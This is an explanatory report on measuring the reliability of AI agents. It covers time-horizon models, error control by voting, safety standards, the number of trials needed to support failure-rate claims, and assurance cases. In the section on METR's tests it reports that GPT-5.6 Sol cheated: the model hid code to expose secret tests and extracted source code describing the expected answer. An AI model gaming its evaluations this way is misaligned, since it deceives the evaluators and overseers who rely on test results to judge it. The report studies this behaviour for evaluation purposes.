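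Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. They had too little data to measure horizons at success rates of 95% or above. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and almost none of them could be faulty. If one task in a hundred were broken, even a perfect agent could not score above 99%.

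### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model that predicts the horizons METR cannot measure. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that an agent has a constant hazard. This means that for every minute of a task, measured in human time, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

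chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task. An agent's horizon for a success rate p, meaning the length of task it completes with that probability, is h × ln p ÷ ln 0.5, where h is its horizon for a 50 per cent success rate and ln is the natural logarithm.

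| Success rate required | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 90% | about 1/7 |
| 99% | about 1/70 |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 |

The model fits a task made of many small parts that must all succeed, like the 100 steps above. The chance of success depends only on the task's total length, however it is divided. Ord took the model's success as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

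Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that figure, Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord judged that his curve fitted the results for several models about as well as METR's did, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

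The constant-hazard model fit people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 0.4 per cent on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20 per cent. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, but Ord noted that combining strong and weak performers could produce the same pattern.

### The prediction for Claude Opus 4.5

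A later model was much further from Ord's prediction. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original set of tasks. If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Chance may explain some of this gap. The upper end of METR's uncertainty range for the 50% horizon was 4.4 times the estimate, or about 21 hours. METR (2026) later reduced this ratio to 2.3 by adding more tasks. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the gap, since 80% horizons in the earlier study were also shorter than Ord's model predicts.

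Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard is constant within each task, but the overall success rate does not follow Ord's curve.

| Length of task | Hard tasks completed | Easy tasks completed | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
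| 30 minutes | 71% | 98% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |

The 50% horizon for the whole set is about three hours. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, but it is only 40 minutes because the agent already fails many of the hard tasks at that length. On long tasks, Ord's model underestimates the success rate. Squaring the 45% success rate at four hours gives 20% at eight hours, but the easy tasks keep the rate at 36%. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

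METR's results show that difficulty does vary this much. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of completing each task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3 per cent of them.

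### Rival curves

Other researchers fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall during a task:

chance of success = exp(−(t ÷ s)^κ).

The number s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is less than 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In 2026 Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that the hazard probably declines as an agent works through a task.

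The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. The table shows what each curve implies, calculated from the published horizons for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, fitted to the 50% horizon | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| METR's curve, fitted to both horizons | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull curve, fitted to both horizons | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

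The 99% figures are extrapolations, and the longest estimate is about 100 times the shortest. A company that needs 99% reliability has to test the agent on its own tasks at that level, because it cannot predict the result from a published 50% or 80% horizon.

Zhao argues that Ord's new conclusion does not follow either. With one run per task, a hazard that falls during each task can produce the same curve as a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Repeated runs can help tell the two apart. If each task has its own constant hazard, an agent is as likely to complete a two-hour task twice in a row as to complete a four-hour task with the same hazard once. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 45 per cent of the two-hour tasks, the same as its success rate on four-hour tasks.

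By the same reasoning, with a constant hazard, the 50% horizon for succeeding four times in a row would be a quarter of the ordinary one. A falling hazard would make it shorter still. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría from METR's data, in which the ordinary horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for four successes in a row. This suggests that the hazard rises during a task, contrary to Ord's revised view that it falls.

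Zhao's analysis also found evidence against a falling hazard for five leading models on METR's original tasks. On the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Other explanations remain possible. For example, runs launched together may succeed or fail together because of a shared server fault, and human time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Zhao also cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which found that repeated runs all agreed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if they were independent. To settle the question, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

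### When the tasks run out

The strongest models now complete so many of METR's tasks that their horizons are hard to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. METR can't find an upper limit without tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. METR's larger set has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others take.

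When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it put the model's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This figure is a lower limit, so it does not show how far Mythos Preview surpassed earlier models.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more attempts to cheat than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, the model hid code in an early submission to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Results are hard to score when a model exploits flaws in the checker, and METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

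| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | – |

Each way of scoring the cheating runs has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding those runs left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

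In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

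### Benchmark tasks and real work

Agents succeed less often on real work than their benchmark horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a report on the company's own researchers, estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Doubling the length of a task lowered October's success rate from 46 to 35 per cent, whereas a constant hazard would have lowered it to about 21. Mixed difficulty is again a likely reason for the smaller drop. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models.

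In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents' 80% horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. The comparison is rough because the models differ and because experts who know a project finish its tasks faster than METR's newcomers would, so the same work counts as shorter. But Naam argues that these differences cannot explain the whole gap, because real work is also messier than a benchmark.

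Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a list by METR's researchers of several ways in which their tasks are easier than real ones, including automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents and few penalties for mistakes. The penalties for mistakes affect how errors compound. An agent that breaks a program in a test can usually repair it and try again, but an agent that sends money to the wrong person may not be able to get it back. The assumption that every error is fatal is more realistic for the second agent.

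### Checking each step

Checking can stop errors from compounding if it happens early enough. If a sound checker examines only the finished result of a 1,000-step task, an agent with a 99 per cent success rate per step will need about 23,000 complete runs on average to get one that passes. If the checker examines every step and the agent repeats only those that fail, the task takes about 1,010 step attempts on average.

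An imperfect checker also helps. If it catches 90 per cent of wrong steps and the agent redoes them correctly, about one step in 1,000 is still wrong when the agent moves on. This makes every horizon in Ord's model about ten times as long. The mistakes that the checker misses still compound, so they now set the limit. The agent must also be able to undo a failed step, so it must check irreversible actions before taking them.

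### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that averaged one error per million moves would complete it only about 35 per cent of the time.

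Meyerson and colleagues had each AI agent work on only one move, so that no agent had to keep track of the whole task. They also discarded responses that showed general warning signs of error. Several agents voted on every move under a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k, in which the program keeps asking for answers until one move has k more votes than any other. If k is 3, a move wins at 3 votes to 0 or 4 to 1, but voting continues at 3 to 1. With this method, the system completed more than a million steps without an error.

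To see why a small lead is enough, suppose each vote is independent and chooses the right move with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative. The right move then wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k).

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle with p at 99 per cent. These are calculations, not the results of the experiment.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of completing the puzzle |
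|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 10,000 | almost zero |
| 3 | about 1 in a million | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
| 5 | about 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by four votes takes only about four votes per move on average, because the agents nearly always agree. Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by about 99, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

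Like majority voting, the rule helps only where the model already favours the right answer. If the model favoured a wrong move at even one of the million positions, that could ruin the whole solution.

The method also relies on two features of the puzzle. The steps are easy to separate, because an agent can work out the next move from only the current position and the previous move. The plan is known in advance. Every second move shifts the smallest disk one peg along in the same direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. A short program can follow this plan without a language model, so the experiment demonstrates a way to control errors but doesn't show that the system can find a plan.

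Many long tasks have neither feature. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody can list the steps of such a task in advance. Votes are also harder to count, because ten agents may suggest ten different repairs, several of which would work. If the agents misunderstand the cause of the fault, they may carry out every step correctly and still fail to fix it.

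## What do standards require, and can testing show that a system meets them?

A company that plans to let an agent work unattended has to choose an acceptable failure rate, then show that the agent stays below it. The main AI standards leave that choice to the developer. Older safety standards for machinery and aircraft set maximum failure rates, but some are far too low for anyone to confirm by testing.

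### NIST's framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), describes "valid and reliable" as the base for six other characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security and fairness. It uses the definition of reliability from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary, which says a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions.

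This is close to the reliability engineers' definition in the first section, and it is just as hard to apply to an agent. NIST recommends using human judgement to choose both the measures and the thresholds. It is more specific about testing, and advises developers to pair every accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the expected use, describe the test method, and keep monitoring the system after release. But an organisation could follow all of this and still deploy an agent that fails one task in ten, if it judged that rate acceptable.

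NIST is revising the framework and has several projects on evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the three parts of a programme that began in February: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In April, NIST (2026) also named research on measuring and evaluating agents among its activities. The agency has drafted two guides:

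- AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March 2026.
- AI 200-2, a draft from August, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. According to ANSI (2026), the method is meant to work for agents as well as for simpler systems.

Both guides are voluntary and cover how to test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST also began testing models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images and text. Using new data avoids one fault in the Princeton study, where agents could look up the answers. Later in the year, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents bypass their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA,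 CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these cover incidents during training and evaluation.

Guidance is still less settled for agents than for models. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, left agent evaluations out of its best-practice document because they raise extra questions about reliability and about the software surrounding the model. It referred readers to AI 800-2, a METR protocol and the study by Rabanser and colleagues. In March, the Princeton researchers had urged NIST to standardise repeated runs, reworded tasks and confidence tests, and to issue guidance that matches reliability requirements to uses such as healthcare and customer service (Princeton University, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026).

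### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers. The relevant rule is Article 15. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must:

- reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle;
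- come with instructions that state their accuracy and how the provider measured it;
- be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having a backup or a fail-safe plan;
- limit feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased outputs.

The article contains no numbers. The European Commission's *Recital 74* links the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art. The required level should therefore rise as technology improves, and a provider whose system fails often could point out that its rivals' systems fail just as often. A regulator could reply that no existing system is good enough for the intended purpose.

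Read literally, "consistently" in Article 15 may require only that a system's accuracy hold up over time, and not that the system give the same answer each time it gets the same request. Shifting, the refund system from the first section, is 60 per cent accurate on every run, although it gets different requests wrong each time. It might comply if 60 per cent were an appropriate level of accuracy.

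Article 15 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the standards that would give developers concrete methods were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

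The Omnibus requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. It also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when writing new aviation rules for AI safety components.

### Numbers for machines and aircraft

The best-known standard for safety equipment is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electronic systems that keep people safe, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers work out how much the equipment must reduce the risk, then choose one of four safety integrity levels.

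| Safety integrity level | Failures when something calls on the equipment | Dangerous failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fewer than 1 in 10 | fewer than 1 per 100,000 hours |
| 2 | fewer than 1 in 100 | fewer than 1 per million hours |
| 3 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 | fewer than 1 per 10 million hours |
| 4 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 | fewer than 1 per 100 million hours |

Aviation has an even stricter target. US and European regulators expect each kind of system failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The number comes from a rough calculation. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among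 them.

These numbers apply to the whole piece of equipment or aircraft system. Neither field requires engineers to measure a separate failure rate for the software. An electrical relay wears out at a measurable rate, but a fault in a program is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for designing and testing software, with stricter methods at higher levels. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

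A language model does not fit this approach well, because no requirement corresponds to any particular one of its billions of learned numbers. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI as "not recommended" for correcting faults at levels 2 to 4. In 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a report on using AI in safety equipment. It divides AI technology into three classes:

- technology that developers can build and review under existing safety standards;
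- technology that existing standards do not fully cover, but for which developers can identify other suitable methods;
- technology for which no suitable set of methods is known.

It also separates uses by how closely the AI is involved. An AI that decides when to shut the valve needs more scrutiny than one that helped engineers design the valve, or one that the engineers have isolated from the safety equipment. TR 5469 offers only guidance. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to turn that guidance into requirements, though following them is voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

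| Document | Does it set a failure rate? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework | No, the organisation chooses | Voluntary, under revision |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No, an "appropriate level" | Law, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| IEC 61508 | Yes, for safety equipment | In use, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Guidance only |
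| Aviation safety rules | Yes, about one per billion flight hours | In force for airliners |

### How many trials a target takes

Suppose a company chooses a maximum failure rate of 1 per cent and tests its agent on tasks drawn at random from real use. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

At a failure rate of 1 per cent, this chance first drops below 5 per cent at 299 trials. If the agent completes all 299, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. The last column below assumes someone spends five minutes checking each result.

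| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 25,000 hours |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy for unattended, high-stakes work, a range covered by the third to fifth rows. One person working full-time would need about 14 years to check the results in the last row.

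A small sample without failures is weak evidence of a low error rate. All 17 proofs that QED's checker accepted were correct, but at 95 per cent confidence this rules out only error rates above about 16 per cent.

A good agent can easily fail a test that allows no failures. An agent that fails at 0.5 per cent of tasks has half the failure rate the company allows, but only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 tasks in a row. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would have to fail only about once in 2,800 tasks. The company can allow a few failures if it plans a longer test. One failure in 473 trials, or two in 628, supports the same claim as none in 299. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed from 2,995 to about 4,700.

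The company has to choose the length of the test in advance and count every attempt. An agent that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-trial test. If developers adjust such an agent 20 times without improving it and test each version, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one version will pass.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

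The same calculation for aviation's target gives about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years for one copy of a system. Ten thousand copies running at once would take 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and considered whether any shortcut would avoid it.

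Software usually improves as developers fix faults, so the time between failures grows. Statisticians can fit a curve to these times and estimate the current failure rate. Butler and Finelli found that such models also need far too much testing to support claims about extremely rare failures. After the last repair, the data contain little information about the faults that remain.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several programs, which then vote on the output. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two fail together less than once in a billion hours. But if one in a thousand of a program's failures also affects another program, two fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Showing that such shared failures are rare enough would take about as much testing as showing that the whole system is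 reliable. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs showed that developers can't just assume independence either.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, but started from what an assessor should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose the assessor begins with no opinion about the failure rate, treating every value as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance that the system runs for another u hours without one is

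t ÷ (t + u).

A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only a 50 per cent chance of getting through the next year. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 99 per cent chance of getting through the next ten hours. It must run for about a billion hours without failing before its chance of failure in the next hour falls to one in a billion.

An assessor who already had good reason to trust the system could reach high confidence sooner. But if the tests last only a few thousand hours, nearly all the confidence in a one-in-a-billion claim must come from that earlier trust. Littlewood and Strigini examined possible grounds for that trust, including a careful development process, experience with similar products and formal proof. All of these helped, but none was strong enough to support such an extreme claim.

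Airliners have a very good safety record, so careful development probably does produce extremely reliable software. Most of the evidence for this comes from years of flights after regulators approved the aircraft. An online agent can build up experience much faster, because millions of people may use it in a day. The difficulty is finding out which of its results were wrong and how much harm the failures do in the meantime.

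### Many runs on a few tasks

Everything so far assumes independent trials, but agent tests often repeat the same tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task once is likely to succeed on it again, so a second run adds less evidence than a new task would. In the extreme case, where the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, 300 runs on 20 tasks amount to 20 trials. If all 300 succeed, the company can rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent.

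Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, showed how to allow for this. They group an evaluation into scenarios, such as retail or banking, then tasks within each scenario, then repeated runs of each task. For one scenario with M tasks and N runs per task,

variance of the average success rate = (τ² + w ÷ N) ÷ M.

Here τ² measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task, and w measures how much outcomes vary between runs of the same task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms of the variance, but adding runs per task shrinks only the w term. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and the true average usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one.

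The table applies this formula to an agent whose chance of success on a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 |

Making 50 times as many runs on the same 20 tasks barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 400 runs over 400 tasks cuts it by nearly two-thirds.

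Milletarì and Kundu used simulated results for 20 tasks, each run 20 times, to show that treating repeated runs as independent understates the uncertainty. The average success rate was 48 per cent. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points and a range of about 43 to 53 per cent. Allowing for the repeated tasks raised the standard error to 7.3 points and widened the range to about 34 to 63 per cent. A company that made this mistake could easily see a difference between two agents where there was none.

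The same reasoning applies to scenarios. An agent tested on hundreds of banking tasks has been tested in only one scenario, so the results provide little evidence of how it would perform in retail. Repeated runs can still help, for example, to find tasks on which an agent is inconsistent. They also help if the company only wants to know how the agent performs on the tasks tested.

NIST has proposed a different way to measure this uncertainty, using a statistical model that estimates both how difficult each question is and how capable each AI system is. On results from 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, the statistical model often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

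### Tests that differ from real use

More data cannot correct a test that contains the wrong mix of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds on 20 per cent of its attempts at one kind of task and 80 per cent at another. If the first kind makes up three-quarters of real use, the agent succeeds 35 per cent of the time. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give 50 per cent, however many runs it included.

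Missing tasks are worse, because they can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 5 per cent of an airline's refund requests involve partly used tickets, the agent gets all of these wrong, and the test includes none of them. The agent could pass 2,995 trials, apparently showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, and then fail on at least 5 per cent of requests in use, more than 50 times that rate. Sampling the airline's own recent requests would avoid this problem, but it would not cover a new type of ticket, or customers who start to phrase their requests differently once they know they are dealing with an agent.

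Mistakes by the checker also weaken the evidence. If the checker notices only half of the failures, 299 apparently successful trials rule out only failure rates above about 2 per cent. The company would need about 600 trials to make its original claim, and it would have to know how often the checker misses a failure.

Even a well-designed test provides direct evidence only about the version of the agent tested. Milletarì and Kundu's calculations assume that the model, its tools and the surrounding software stay fixed. Changing any of them may introduce new failures, so the earlier trials become weaker evidence of the agent's reliability. Researchers at Princeton University recommended regular retesting for this reason.

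Milletarì and Kundu's own data show how an average can hide such changes. They compared two versions of Qwen-3.8-27b, an open model from Alibaba, on 507 business tasks in five scenarios. Further training had raised the average success rate in every scenario, by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points. But the observed success rate fell on 126 tasks, rose on 291 and stayed the same on 90. Chance accounts for some of these 417 changes, since only 164 were statistically significant. Still, a company that used the agent mainly for tasks that got worse would get worse results by switching to the further-trained version.

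A provider can also update a model before testing is finished. If staff check 100 results a day, a test of 2,995 trials takes a month. A company whose provider changes the model every few weeks would never finish the test on one version. It could ask the provider for a fixed version and test each replacement before switching, though the provider may eventually withdraw the old version.

### Assurance cases

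Trials alone cannot support the strongest claims, so engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways combine trial results with other evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. They break the main claim into smaller claims and support each one with evidence.

For an airline's refund agent, the main claim might be that it pays out a wrong refund on fewer than one request in 10,000. The smaller claims might be:

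1. On a random sample of recent requests, the agent wrongly approves fewer than one in 1,000. The evidence is a test of 2,995 requests without such an error.
2. A separate program blocks any refund that breaks the ticket's written rules. The evidence is a proof or a thorough review of that program.
3. The agent can issue refunds only through that program. The evidence is an inspection of its access to the airline's systems.
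4. Staff repeat the test whenever the model changes. The evidence is the airline's procedure and its records.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a strict version of this method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The smaller claims must together establish the main one, and any gap between them counts as a fault in the argument. Assessors also look for defeaters, specific reasons a claim might be false. "The sample contains no partly used tickets" would be a defeater for the first claim above. It stays on record until somebody answers it, for example by adding those requests to the test. The argument is complete when the assessors cannot think of any realistic new information that would change their decision.

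Bloomfield and Rushby also propose judging a piece of evidence the way one would judge a checker's verdict, by how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Showing that the agent handles ten easy refunds is weak evidence, because a poor agent would probably handle them too.

### Guards

Bloomfield and Rushby applied their approach to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Conventional assurance requires an almost complete understanding of how every critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for systems that learn from data. They therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that block dangerous actions. The program that enforces the airline's ticket rules is one such component.

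A guard can support a much stronger claim than testing the AI alone. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how much stronger, in a paper on systems with two channels, one of which is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. The chance that a dangerous error gets through is at most

(chance that the AI makes the error) × (chance that the guard has any fault).

If the AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 requests, and the evidence supports a 1 per cent chance that the guard has any fault, an error gets through at most once in 100,000 requests. Testing the whole system to that level would take nearly 300,000 trials, whereas testing the AI alone to one error in 1,000 requests takes 2,995. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a faulty guard misses every error the AI makes, so it does not depend on the AI and the guard failing independently.

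The 1 per cent is the weak point, because it is a judgement about a proof or a review and no number of trials can confirm it directly. The guard might also enforce the wrong rule. If the airline's staff misunderstood the refund policy, they could have written the same misunderstanding into both the agent's instructions and the guard's specification, and the guard would then approve the refunds it was supposed to stop.

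Guards also need a rule that a simple program can apply. A guard can block a refund larger than the fare, but it cannot tell whether a customer's account of a family emergency is true. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars. A simple program can calculate a safe distance from the vehicle in front, but the car first has to recognise that vehicle, which usually takes AI. They suggest using several different methods of perception and restricting the conditions in which the car may drive, but they accept that some trust in the AI will remain.

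### Criticisms of assurance cases

Nancy Leveson, who carried out the experiment with Knight, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She thinks engineers should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

The best-known example is the RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the work on it was badly flawed and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Most of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

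Bloomfield and Rushby's defeaters partly answer this criticism because they require a search for faults. They help only if the people searching are free to report what they find. An AI company that writes and reviews its own case and profits from the release has a reason to stop looking early.

Other critics doubt that anyone can measure how much confidence a finished case deserves. Researchers have proposed formulas that combine the strength of each piece of evidence into a single figure. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen of these proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) and found that they could produce implausible results, such as high overall confidence despite a serious gap in the evidence. A regulator reading the airline's case would learn less from such a figure than from knowing how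 many requests the airline tested, on which version of the agent, who reviewed the guard, and which defeaters remain unanswered.

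## Must a system verify its own answers to count as intelligent?

In an assurance case, people gather the evidence that a system works. Some researchers think a system that always depends on people for this evidence lacks something essential to intelligence. Others think intelligence has little to do with checking, or that an intelligent system is bound to make mistakes.

### Sutton's verification principle

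Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that a successful AI must be able to tell for itself whether it is working correctly. Under his "Verification Principle", a system can create and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself.

His main example is chess. Many early programs followed hand-written rules about what kind of move to make in each kind of position. Programmers kept adding rules to cover more positions, and the rules affected one another in unexpected ways, so the programs became unreliable and needed constant repair. Programs that searched through possible continuations soon surpassed them. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored each possible move by following the lines of play it led to, so programmers didn't have to specify which move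 to choose.

Deep Blue's checking went no further than the choice of move. It could not search to the end of the game, so it scored the positions it reached with a function that people had tuned, and it never tested that function. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, improved its own scoring. In simplified form, it estimated its chance of winning at each position and then moved that estimate towards the one it made a turn later:

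new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate).

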